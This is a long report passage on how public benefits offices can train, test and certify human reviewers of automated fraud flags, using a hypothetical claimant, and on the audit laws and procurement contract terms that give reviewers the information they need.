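Pell's office could start with a competency matrix, a table of the skills each job requires. The EDPS wants an up-to-date one for every role that deals with a critical system. Its checklist contains no sample, but a short one for the benefits office might look like this.

| Skill | Caseworker | Second officer | Statistician | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a payroll transfer | Yes | Yes | No | Decides ten practice claims |
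| Explain what a score of 78 means | Yes | Yes | Yes | Explains it to a colleague who plays the claimant |
| Know what to ask before refusing | Yes | Yes | No | Drafts a refusal letter |
| Estimate the false positive rate | No | No | Yes | Works through last quarter's sample |

The last column matters most, because attending a course doesn't prove a skill.

New staff would then learn what the software can do and practise on cases it got wrong. A trainer could hand out a file like Pell's, with the 78 and the income gap at the top, let the caseworkers decide it, and then explain the payroll transfer. The next file should look almost the same but involve a claimant who did hide a second job. Otherwise, caseworkers might learn that two employers always mean a duplicate.

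There is better evidence for practice on known failures than for most of the checklist. The EDPS's 2025 report cites research on industrial process control in which people who experienced failures during training showed less automation bias. That finding may not apply to caseworkers, who do different work from plant operators, and the trials of AI training described earlier didn't test this kind of exercise separately.

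The EDPS also wants organisations to test periodically how staff decide without the system. Once a month, the office could hide the flag and score on a few claims and compare the caseworker's decisions with the right answers. The 2025 report cites the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 in support of the general idea. The autopilot disengaged after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors. The pilots, who had too little training in flying by hand under those conditions, failed to recover from a stall, and all 228 people on board died. The crash is a good reason to practise without automation, but it doesn't show how many claims a caseworker must decide unaided to stay in practice.

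On workload, the checklist calls for a maximum number of cases per shift, no other duties during review, and breaks for people who make distressing or high-stakes decisions. The ICO asks more loosely for "a manageable caseload". Aviation research cited by the EDPS suggests that time pressure worsens automation bias, so some limit is sensible. Nobody has established the right limit for benefit claims, but the office could look for one with the shorter-queue test described earlier.

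Some of the remaining measures rest mainly on judgement. The EDPS wants organisations to rotate staff between tasks so that they don't slip into habits, and to audit a sample of decisions, for example 10%. Both ideas are reasonable, but the EDPS cites no trial showing that either improves review. An office that finds rotation disruptive could more easily justify dropping it than dropping practice on known failures.

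The EDPS wants organisations to re-examine their oversight whenever a system changes, because an update can make reviewers' training obsolete. The ICO adds that a reviewer's mistakes can get into the system, for example if the vendor retrains Pell's software on this year's decisions. It therefore wants organisations to log what reviewers do and why, and to be able to reopen the cases of "one rogue human reviewer".

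### What a second reviewer adds

For decisions with legal or other serious effects, such as withdrawing someone's money, the checklist calls for at least two people to review the case independently. The EDPS describes two ways to do this. In sequential review, the second person sees the first one's decision and confirms or challenges it. In parallel review, neither reviewer knows the other's decision, which takes more work but prevents one opinion from influencing the other.

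How much a second reviewer helps depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose, as before, that a caseworker clears 70% of wrong flags and mistakenly clears 10% of right ones, and that two such caseworkers err independently. If either can clear a flag, they will miss only 9% of the wrong flags (0.3 × 0.3). The office would then refuse 88 honest claimants instead of 294, but would let through 30 fraudulent claims instead of 16. If both have to agree before the office clears a flag, about two fraudulent claims would get through, but the office would refuse 500 honest claimants. In this example, the rule for settling disagreements affects honest claimants more than the decision to add a second reviewer. The EDPS asks for a documented way to break ties.

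The office could save time by sending only the proposed refusals to the second caseworker. She would read 438 files instead of 1,140, and on the same assumptions the result would be the same as letting either caseworker clear a flag. In practice she would probably do a little worse, because she would know that a colleague wanted to refuse.

These figures also hold only if the caseworkers tend to miss different errors, so it would be better to pair a caseworker with someone who has different experience, such as a former payroll clerk, than with the colleague who trained her.

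### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

An office can find out how many errors its reviewers catch by placing known mistakes, called seeded errors, among their cases. Airports have long used a similar method, Threat Image Projection, which the EDPS describes. The X-ray machine displays a fictional weapon in a real bag at unpredictable moments, and the screener learns immediately whether she spotted it. Real weapons are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no practice at finding them.

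The EDPS includes regular "anomaly injections" in its checklist, provided that they don't harm anyone or make the reviewers' work worse. It also wants organisations to record both accuracy and speed. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" as an optional measure, in which a reviewer who disagrees with the AI receives deliberately misleading information, presumably to see whether she sticks to a well-founded view.

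In Pell's office, a benefits specialist could prepare 60 test claims from old files, with the names and details changed. The flag would be wrong in 30 of them and right in the rest. The specialist would decide the correct answer to each claim in advance, using only documents that a caseworker could obtain. Someone would also have to play the employer, because a good caseworker will call the employer. The office would mix the claims into the normal queue over several weeks and remove each one before it triggered a letter or a payment.

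The office needs the 30 correct flags because a caseworker who cleared every flag would catch all 30 wrong ones. If a caseworker clears 24 of the 30 wrong flags and only 3 of the 30 correct ones, the office knows she is telling them apart.

A reviewer who catches 24 of 30 has a measured rate of 80%, but she might have done better or worse with another set of claims. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%, using the Wilson method, which works better than the simplest textbook formula for small samples. A colleague who catches 27 of 30 has an interval of about 74% to 97%. The two intervals overlap so much that a manager would have no good reason to rank one reviewer above the other or pay them differently.

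To be fairly sure that a caseworker catches at least 80% of errors, an office would need her to find 29 of the 30. Measuring one person's rate to within about five percentage points would take roughly 250 wrong flags, but each caseworker in the example has only 114 flags of any kind to review. Results for the whole team are more precise. If ten caseworkers together catch 240 of 300 errors, the interval is 75% to 84%, or somewhat wider if they all saw the same 30 claims. Seeded tests are therefore more useful for checking whether a training course or a shorter queue has helped the team than for deciding who is competent.

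The errors a reviewer misses can also show what to teach. If five of a caseworker's six misses involve payroll transfers, she needs an hour with a payroll clerk rather than another general course on automation bias.

But the specialist can plant only the kinds of error she knows about. If nobody in the office had heard of double-counted wages, no test claim would contain them, and a caseworker could score 30 out of 30 and still refuse Pell. Successful appeals are a good source of test claims because they contain mistakes the office missed. Caseworkers who discover that they are being tested may also become more careful than usual. The office should tell them that some claims are tests, because secret tests would damage trust, but not which ones.

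### Why override rates mislead

Overrides are much easier to count than detected errors, and the EDPS lists override frequency next to error detection as a possible performance measure. The two measures can give opposite impressions of a reviewer. Suppose two caseworkers each receive 100 flags, of which 86 are wrong, and each clears 62. Their override frequency is the same, even though one checks every file and the other picks 62 at random.

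| Caseworker | Flags cleared | Honest people cleared | Honest people refused | Fraudulent claims let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the files | 62 | 61 | 25 | 1 |
| Picks at random | 62 | 53 | 33 | 9 |

A manager who looked only at override rates would think the two reviewers were equally good. If she then set a target rate of, say, 70%, both could meet it by clearing a few more flags without opening the files.

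The override rate can also change for several reasons. It might fall because the vendor improved the software, the office raised the threshold, or caseworkers stopped checking the flags. Recording the reasons for each override, as the ICO proposes, would help the office tell which explanation applies. But the log would not cover wrong flags that caseworkers let stand, so the office would still need seeded errors or a second reading to find those.

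### Should the law require such tests?

While the AI Act was still a draft, an article in The Parliament Magazine proposed compulsory tests of human oversight. It opens with a fatal crash in 2018, when a self-driving car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before hitting Elaine Herzberg. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes, and the operator had stopped supervising it. The article criticizes the Act for assuming that designers have made effective oversight possible. It also reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

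The proposal would require randomised controlled trials of high-risk systems as part of the assessment before they are sold. For Pell's software, researchers could randomly give caseworkers good scores, faulty scores or no scores and compare their decisions. Reviewers should be able to use good advice and reject bad advice. If a trial showed that a system created or worsened biases that reviewers couldn't prevent, nobody should use it in that form.

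The Act as adopted contains no such requirement. A buyer would certainly learn more from a trial than from a list of design features, but the vendor would choose the reviewers and might give them plenty of time and no queue. Green's version avoids this problem by making the agency that uses the system test its own staff, but small agencies could hardly afford to do so. A workable division would have the vendor run the large trial and each office run a short seeded test to see whether its own caseworkers come close to the trial's results.

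Repeated updates are harder to deal with because a randomised trial might take months, and the vendor may release two new versions in that time. The law would have to specify which changes require a new trial, and vendors would have an incentive to describe most of their changes as minor.

### What a certificate can show

Certification is a third party's formal statement that a person or thing meets a standard. Four kinds of certificate could be relevant to Pell's case, and people can easily overestimate what each one proves.

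| Holder | Example | What it shows | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Exam run under ISO/IEC 17024 | She passed a test of set knowledge or skills | Whether she catches this system's errors |
| Product | AI Act conformity assessment | The design is meant to allow oversight | Who oversees it, and how well |
| Organisation | ISO/IEC 42001 | It has procedures for managing AI, including staff competence | Whether the procedures lead to good decisions |
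| Auditor | ISO/IEC 42006; California's register | The auditor meets certain rules, or has at least declared its methods | Whether a particular audit was any good |

ISO/IEC 17024 is an international standard for organisations that certify people. They must work out what a job requires, examine candidates fairly and consistently, and require certificate holders to renew. Because the standard covers any occupation, it doesn't specify what a reviewer should know. Existing certificates in AI governance, such as the one offered by the privacy association IAPP, rely on multiple-choice exams. A caseworker who passed one would know what automation bias is but wouldn't have had to identify it in her own work.

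The AI Act's conformity assessment covers the product. For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including public benefits, the vendor carries out the assessment itself, and only some biometric systems need an outside body. A CE mark on Pell's software would therefore mean that the vendor had declared that its design meets the Act's requirements, including those on human oversight. This is certification only in a loose sense, since no third party has to be involved.

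Technical standards could make the vendor's declaration more informative. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting standards for the Act that cover human oversight, and ISO has been working on separate guidance. A vendor that follows a European standard officially recognised under the Act is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. Buyers would learn far more from a standard that required vendors to publish how many errors people caught in tests than from one that required only an override button.

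ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and internal audits. It requires the organisation to decide what competence its staff need, make sure they have it and keep evidence. If Pell's office applied for a certificate, the auditor would ask for something like the competency matrix and then for proof that the office follows it. The office could pass even if the matrix required little competence, as long as the office followed it. Buyers and claimants should also check the certificate's scope, because it may cover a department other than the one that decides claims.

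Auditors need checking too, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their audit teams. In Britain's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the government planned to bring together a group of organisations to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors, which could later become the basis for professional certification. These steps could improve audits of Pell's software, but they are aimed at assessors, not at the caseworkers who review claims.

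### California's register of auditors

California went further in September 2026, when its governor signed a law that creates a public register of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that he signed it together with SB 813, which concerns independent organisations that verify whether AI systems comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law.

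To register in California, an auditor must name the laws it audits under, list any certifications it holds and describe its procedures, including the basis for any claim that they are accurate. It may black out trade secrets. There is no exam, and the auditor itself judges whether its team collectively has the necessary knowledge, as the law requires, unless the state uses its power to adopt further standards. The register must carry a notice that California doesn't endorse the auditors on it.

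The rules on independence are more demanding. An auditor can't assess its own work or assign a person who held a relevant job at the audited company during the previous 12 months. Earlier drafts would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final text only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterward could still be lenient.

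The audit report must describe what the auditor couldn't examine, including gaps in the evidence. This is one of the law's most useful provisions, because an auditor who never watched anyone review a case would have to say so if review was within the audit's scope. But under the law, the report goes to the audited company, not to the public. Outsiders can look up the auditor and report misconduct, and the state can remove an offender from the register, but outsiders will find it hard to recognise a careless audit without reading the report.

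### What New York learned from compulsory audits

New York City's experience shows that much can go wrong with bias audits even when the results are public. Since July 2023, the city's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring or promotion software to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have often treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city sets no minimum. Employers don't have to act on a bad result, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

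These audits don't test human review, although whether the law applies depends partly on how people use the software's output. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, the law applies if an employer relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer can therefore conclude that it needs no audit because its managers give the score no more weight than the interview, and nobody routinely checks whether they do.

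This makes compliance difficult to measure. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, found only 13 different audit reports. Outsiders can't tell which employers the law covers, so the study didn't conclude that every other employer was breaking it. It calls this situation "null compliance".

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and found 44 reports covering 116 audits up to November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all such software falls under the law, so the gap overstates how many companies are breaking it. Two of the six researchers work for the ACLU, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but the team has published its data and code for others to check.

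Many of the audits they found had little value. Most used records of real applicants, but 16% of the reports relied on test data, and in at least one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Employers may also pool their records with those of other companies that use the same software. A candidate who reads the audit on an employer's website often can't tell whether it includes anyone who applied there.

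Missing data was an even bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose 50 more people in the example above applied without stating their sex. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, it would have selected 40 of 150 women, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If it selected them all, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, though they acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share fell to 28%.

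One auditor gave tools a "pass" despite lacking demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool in any respect.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, didn't catch these problems. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's public auditor, called its enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases, DLA Piper reports. DCWP's reviewers hadn't followed the agency's own workbook or consulted the technical experts in another city office.

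In effect, the comptroller gave DCWP's reviewers the independent second reading that the EDPS recommends. The comparison is rougher than a seeded test, because some of the 17 potential breaches may not be real. Still, it is far more informative than the agency's count of 32 completed reviews, and it shows that having experts nearby doesn't help if nobody consults them.

Complaints didn't make up for the weak reviews. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page invites people to report employers that lack an audit, but 75% of the test calls the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the agency. Any organisation could use similar calls, which are also a simple form of seeded testing, to check whether requests for human review reach a reviewer.

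DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and promised staff training, written procedures, and interviews and software demonstrations where appropriate. In September 2026 it announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists with an initial budget of $4 million, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). It has also proposed a rule to stop companies from escaping liability under consumer law by blaming their technology. The agency's record settlement that month, $131.5 million from DoorDash, concerned delivery workers' pay, not hiring software, so the new division's ability to enforce Local Law 144 is still untested. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

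In December 2025 the state also wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 and does nothing might now have to defend itself in court. This gives employers a reason to act on bad audit results, but also to choose an auditor who won't find any problems.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send their audits to the regulator and that the regulator publish all of them in one place. They also want old audits to stay available, because some companies had replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address. These changes would make bad audits easier to find but would do little to prevent them unless the regulator also employed people who could recognise them.

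### Should reviewers have to be certified?

Compulsory certificates would set the same minimum standard for all reviewers. Claimants in small towns and large cities alike could expect their caseworkers to know what a false positive is. Caseworkers could take the qualification with them when they changed jobs, and a small office wouldn't have to write its own exam. A certificate might also help a reviewer resist a manager who discouraged overrides, because she could reply, as a doctor or an accountant might, that complying would violate her profession's standards.

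But a requirement can quickly become paperwork, as it did in New York, where the law required an audit and some employers posted one that contained almost no useful information. If the law required certified reviewers, training companies would have a strong incentive to sell the shortest course that qualified. An exam could also exclude capable reviewers. A caseworker who has handled benefits for 20 years and can spot a payroll transfer at a glance may do badly on a multiple-choice test about machine learning, while a graduate who has never seen a payslip may pass easily.

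Much of what a reviewer needs to know also applies to only one system. The fact that Pell's software counts wages twice after a payroll transfer would be useless in a city that used another vendor, and might become useless in her own office after the next update. A national syllabus couldn't include such details, and a certificate valid for three years couldn't show that a reviewer's knowledge of them was current.

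Aviation separates general competence from knowledge of a particular machine. An airline pilot needs a licence and a type rating for the aircraft she flies, and has to pass regular checks in a simulator. Similarly, reviewers could hold a basic certificate in error rates, automation bias and the relevant law, and pass a short test on the system they use. The test would consist largely of cases with deliberately planted errors, and a pass would expire when the software changed substantially. Preparing 60 such benefit claims would cost much less than a flight simulator.

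No trial described so far has compared certified reviewers with uncertified ones, so it would be premature to require the basic certificate everywhere. The test on the particular system is easier to justify because it measures what the office wants to know. An office that wrote its own test might make it too easy, so offices that use the same software could write test claims for one another. They could record the result as "24 of 30 wrong flags cleared, version 3, May" instead of "passed", so that a tribunal or an auditor could judge how much the result meant.

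Whoever writes the claims for version 4 will need to know how it differs from version 3, and only the vendor's engineers can tell them.

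## How can procurement secure what reviewers need?

Unless the contract requires it, the vendor's engineers may refuse to explain version 4 to Joan Pell's benefits office or to share much of the other information caseworkers need, such as the software's error rates and known failures. The office has the most influence before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale. The contract therefore often determines what reviewers can find out for years afterwards.

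An agency that buys software also buys policy choices, as Mulligan and Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019). The designers decide what the system predicts, which data it learns from and whether it should risk more false positives or more false negatives. An official who proposed holding payments to everyone who seemed to have an undeclared employer would have to defend that rule to colleagues and perhaps to the public. Pell's office got much the same result from its software and only had to run a proper competition between vendors. American purchasing law mainly covers price, fair bidding and competition, and generally only a losing bidder can challenge a contract.

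Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, the risk software in the Loomis case. When Loomis asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, the federal government's lawyer conceded that using gender in such scores raised a serious constitutional question. He still advised the court not to take the case, partly because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender, and the court declined. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that Wisconsin had discussed the matter before buying the software.

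They also cite a study by Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, who sent public records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, which runs the child-welfare hotline described earlier, supplied its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the software was meant to solve or how to measure its success. But most of the courts that received requests claimed to be exempt, so a refusal doesn't prove that an agency knew nothing.

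### Why buyers don't get the facts

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, held two workshops with 23 vendors and buyers in autumn 2022. The DRCF's *Transparency in the procurement of algorithmic systems* reports that some purchasing teams knew so little that they asked vendors, "Does this solution contain an algorithm?"

Vendors complained that competitors reported whichever performance figure looked best. A company could, for example, test age-checking software only on photos taken in ideal conditions. A buyer who can't judge such figures may choose the vendor that hides its failures. Training for users was not widespread, and vendors more often sent updated documents or answered questions online.

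Some vendors feared that buyers would copy their product if they learned too much about it. This worry is reasonable for source code but not for error rates, because nobody could rebuild Pell's software from the fact that it wrongly flags 30% of honest people who changed employer.

The workshops were too small to show how common these problems are, and DRCF didn't say whether the buyers included public bodies. But the vendors had little reason to invent complaints about how their own industry sells software.

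### From the first idea to the bids

Before it contacts vendors, the office should write down which decision the software will support, what will count as fraud and which error would do more harm. American federal agencies follow OMB memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), under which staff with different expertise work on a purchase together. OMB's examples of expertise include purchasing, computing, privacy, civil rights and law, but not front-line review. Pell's office should add a caseworker, who can explain what she would need on her screen, and a payroll clerk, who might mention transfers while they are still easy to add to the specification. A benefits lawyer has to judge whether the planned use is lawful.

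The office should then ask every bidder for the same figures, including the number of right and wrong flags at several thresholds and the share of fraudulent claims in the test. A statistician can judge the answers. A certificate in a bid is useful only if someone checks what the certifier examined. The questionnaire should be short. Vendors told DRCF they received long standard forms full of irrelevant questions, which take up a lot of a small company's time.

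### Testing bids on local claims

The office can learn more by running the competing products on its own past claims. Under M-25-22, agencies must test proposed systems as far as practicable before choosing one. When agencies independently evaluate a system under the contract, they must use data that the vendor can't see and that resemble the real cases as closely as possible. A vendor that had seen the data could adjust its software to do well on the test.

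Suppose the office prepares 2,000 old claims, 40 of them fraudulent. Vendor A's software flags 32 of the fraudulent claims and 196 honest ones. Vendor B's flags 28 fraudulent claims and 98 honest ones. Vendor A can advertise that its software catches 80% of fraud, compared with 70% for B's, while Vendor B can advertise 94.5% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for A's. B's flags are correct 22% of the time, compared with 14% for A's.

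The statistician would add that A caught four more frauds than B, a difference that could be due to chance. B's advantage for honest claimants is much clearer. If A really is better at catching fraud, the office must decide whether catching four more frauds is worth holding 98 more honest people's payments. This is one of the policy choices Mulligan and Bamberger have in mind, and senior officials should make it openly before they compare prices.

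A benefits specialist has to decide the 2,000 claims afresh, because the original decisions may contain the same mistakes as the software. She should also add some payroll transfers, in case the sample contains too few to expose double counting. At 20 minutes a claim, the work would take almost 670 hours, which few small offices could spare.

### What the contract should contain

The terms below are written in plain words, and a lawyer would have to adapt them to local law.

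| Subject | Term | Use in Pell's office |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | The vendor will describe what the software predicts, which data it uses, what they leave out and when it is known to fail. | A trainer writes the caseworkers' one-page guide, with a warning about payroll transfers. |
| Error rates by group | Every six months, the vendor will use results from the office to report right and wrong flags for each group the office names. | The statistician notices the wrong flags on people who changed employer. |
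| Case-level logs | For each claim, the software will record the inputs and their sources, the score, the threshold, the version and what the caseworker saw. The office may copy and keep these records. | The second officer sees which employers the tax data listed on the day of the refusal. |
| Notice of updates | The vendor will give 30 days' notice of any change that could alter a score, and let the office test it and return to the old version. | The benefits specialist runs her test claims on version 4. |
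| Audit access | Once a year, and after any serious error, an expert chosen by the office may test the software and question its engineers. | A data specialist asks how the software recognises an employer. |
| Training | The vendor will train reviewers on real cases that the software got wrong, and again after major changes. | A new caseworker practises on a file with duplicate wages. |
| Help in appeals | Within ten working days, an engineer will answer written questions from the office or a tribunal about a decision. | The judge learns why Pell scored 78 before the hearing. |
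| Limits on secrecy | The vendor may not withhold any of this from the office, a court or a regulator. It must mark and justify each passage it wants them to keep confidential. | The tribunal can order disclosure of one disputed page to Pell's expert. |

The office needs a way to enforce these terms. It could withhold part of the fee if a report is late, and suspend the software after a serious error without paying for the lost time. Vendors will charge for the extra work, so the office should ask them to price appeal help and training in their bids. If it waits until a tribunal has asked a question, it will have to pay whatever the vendor demands.

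### From delivery to exit

Under the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), delivery takes place when the vendor tells the buyer that the system meets the agreed conditions and is ready to use. An office that adopts these clauses should add its own acceptance test to the main contract and withhold part of the price until the system passes.

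For that test, caseworkers could decide claims with planted errors on the office's own computers, and the benefits specialist would mark their decisions. A technician would check that the logs contain everything the contract requires and that a flag stays cleared after a caseworker clears it. The Commission's clauses require the vendor to test the system in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks, but only a test with the office's staff can show whether they can use it.

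The software can get worse after launch, even without an update, because conditions change. If many local employers moved their payroll to outside firms, double counting would become more common. M-25-22 requires contracts to let agencies monitor performance regularly, for example every quarter or twice a year. Pell's office needs a statistician to read the results, caseworkers to report odd cases and a contract manager with authority to withhold payment.

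The office should also plan for the end of the contract, since Pell's appeal could reach the tribunal after the office has changed vendors. Under the Commission's clauses, the vendor must hand over the logs it controls when the contract ends. The office should check that it can open these files before it pays the last invoice. It also needs the right to run old claims on the old version until the time limit for appeals has passed. OMB recommends deciding in advance what would justify giving up a system. The office might choose to stop using its system if fewer than one flag in ten proved correct.

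### The EU clauses and M-25-22

The Commission's clauses come closest to a ready-made contract. A public body can attach them to its main agreement, which still has to cover matters such as price. They are voluntary and don't represent the Commission's official position. According to the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, there is also a commentary and a shorter version for systems that aren't high-risk. M-25-22 is an instruction to federal agencies about what to arrange. It applies to contracts from bidding rounds that opened at least 180 days after 3 April 2025, and doesn't cover city or state offices.

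| Subject | Commission's clauses for high-risk AI | M-25-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Long lists of required contents | Enough for the agency's impact assessment in high-impact uses |
| Error rates by group | Included where applicable | No express term |
| Case-level logs | The system must record events; live access is optional | No express term |
| Notice of updates | New documents after each "substantial modification" | Agencies should consider requiring notice of new features |
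| Audit access | Yearly and after a substantial modification | Regular independent evaluation |
| Training | As a safeguard, if applicable | Through the separate memorandum M-25-21 |
| Help in appeals | Optional | Through M-25-21 |
| Limits on secrecy | Optional right to share details with affected people | The agency may share test methods and results internally |

If the office includes the optional term on explaining individual decisions, the vendor must supply the technical information needed to explain Pell's, including source code, and let the office share it with her where necessary. Without that term, the vendor has no express duty to help. M-25-22 protects sharing only within the agency, so it wouldn't cover sharing with a claimant's lawyer.

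The Commission's definition of "substantial modification" is another weak point. It covers changes after delivery that the vendor's initial assessment did not foresee and that affect compliance or alter the system's purpose. The vendor could decide in good faith that a new way of matching employers' names does neither, even though it changes hundreds of scores. The wording in the table above, "any change that could alter a score", would be safer.

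A buyer who adopts every clause must still fill in the annexes on required accuracy and measures for human oversight, which the Commission leaves blank. An office that writes "appropriate accuracy" in the accuracy annex has obtained almost nothing, and setting a useful figure requires someone who understands the trade-off between vendors A and B. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls the March 2025 update minor and finds that the commentary does little to help buyers apply the clauses.

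### Other buying instruments

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, put a newer clause on language models into effect on 19 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the model must come with "commercially reasonable means" of human oversight. If the system retrieves documents or works in several steps, users must also be able to see a summary of the steps it recorded. If such a system drafted Pell's assessment, the summary might show that the system had never opened her payslips, but it wouldn't explain the model's internal reasoning.

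The clause applies only if the language model is a material feature of what the government is buying. Under the clause, the outputs that count as government data do not include logs, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). An agency that wants to own and keep the logs should therefore add its own contract term.

Britain has relied more on advice. The government published its *Guidelines for AI procurement* in 2020 and added general advice on buying AI in its *AI Playbook* of February 2025. Under the 2020 guidelines, buyers should assess the AI's likely impact at the start and revisit the assessment at key points. Sanchez-Graells objects that the guidelines contain little on how to do this and nothing on how to write a contract that controls a vendor.

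Local governments in the United States can use free templates from the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that the city of San José set up in 2023. The templates include a model vendor agreement and a fact sheet on which vendors describe their system. A city office may find these easier to adapt than clauses for the EU's high-risk systems, but the office still needs someone who can tell whether a completed fact sheet makes sense.

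There is little evidence that any of these instruments improve review. Neither the Commission's clauses nor M-25-22 comes with data on whether reviewers catch more errors under contracts that follow them. An office can agree to a yearly audit and never carry it out, so counting such contracts wouldn't show whether review had improved. Researchers could repeat Brauneis and Goodman's requests with agencies that have adopted standard clauses and similar agencies that haven't. If both groups were equally unable to explain their software, the clauses would have achieved little.

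### Can an inexperienced buyer control a vendor?

Every stage of the purchase needs people who can judge the vendor's answers, because an office without them may not notice what information the vendor has left out. Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, doubts in *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?* that most public buyers have such people. He argues that contracts can regulate vendors only if the duties are clear, someone can enforce them and the buyer has capable staff. In 2022, Britain's civil service had almost 4,000 vacancies in data and technology.

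Outside consultants can fill the gap for a while, but Sanchez-Graells thinks relying on them makes it worse in the long run. The body that arranges purchases for the British public sector set up a £200 million scheme for buying AI services and invited organisations "new to AI" to use it. He objects that consultants take their knowledge with them when they leave and that several public bodies may pay for the same advice. Some firms that advise on AI also sell it.

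Better skills wouldn't remove the buyer's conflict of interest. Sanchez-Graells, in *Governing the Assessment and Taking of Risks in Digital Procurement Governance*, stresses that a public body that wants to use a system is a poor judge of whether it should. He sees only limited value in outside certification, because technology companies heavily influence the standards that certifiers apply.

*External oversight and mandatory requirements for public sector digital technology adoption* (2023) proposes an independent "AI in the Public Sector Authority". New laws would set minimum requirements for public bodies and their vendors, and contracts could simply refer to those requirements. The authority would approve technical standards or write its own. Public bodies would need a licence from it for each project before using the system, whereas Canada's peer reviewers can only advise. Over time,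 the authority could exempt well-understood uses and organisations with proven expertise.

The authority could ask Pell's vendor once, on behalf of every city, how the software recognises an employer. But it would need the same scarce experts as everyone else, and a queue for licences could delay useful software. Sanchez-Graells replies that doubts about the authority's abilities apply just as much to the public buyers who now have to do this work separately. This is a stronger argument for bringing experts together than for licensing every project, since a licence for the software wouldn't show how many flags are correct in a particular city.

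### Sharing the work

Public bodies can bring experts together without waiting for a new regulator. Suppose 20 small offices, each handling 500 claims a year, form a shared buying team. If they split the 2,000 test claims between them, each office would spend about 33 hours on the work instead of 670. A vendor would also be more reluctant to lose all 20 customers than to lose one.

Sharing also makes the error rates more reliable. In an office with 500 claims, perhaps 50 honest claimants changed employer. If the software wrongly flags 15 of them, the rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 44%. If the proportions were the same in all 20 offices, the software would wrongly flag 300 of 1,000 people, and the interval would narrow to 27% to 33%. A caseworker could then rely on the figure, provided the offices have similar claimants and record changes of employer in the same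 way.

Standard clauses save each office from writing its own contract, and vendors are less likely to dismiss a demand that every customer makes. Someone still has to fill in the accuracy figures and read the reports, and a central expert unit could do this for many offices. Mulligan and Bamberger look to two teams of American government technologists, the US Digital Service and 18F, as a model. In early 2025, the Trump administration turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service and closed 18F. Offices that depend on such a unit should therefore keep copies of its test claims and reports, and train at least one employee to use them.

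These arrangements address much of Sanchez-Graells's objection about skills, but not the one about conflicts of interest. Twenty offices that all hope to save money on caseworkers could share a buying team and still accept a weak product. An outside body with the power to refuse a purchase would also help when the software can stop people's income.

### Buyers with little bargaining power

The US government had to compromise over the GSA clause, even though it is the world's largest buyer, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that GSA narrowed the clause's scope and dropped several terms after industry criticism and more than 75 comments in the summer. Many of the changes had nothing to do with human review, but a small city negotiating alone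 is unlikely to do better.

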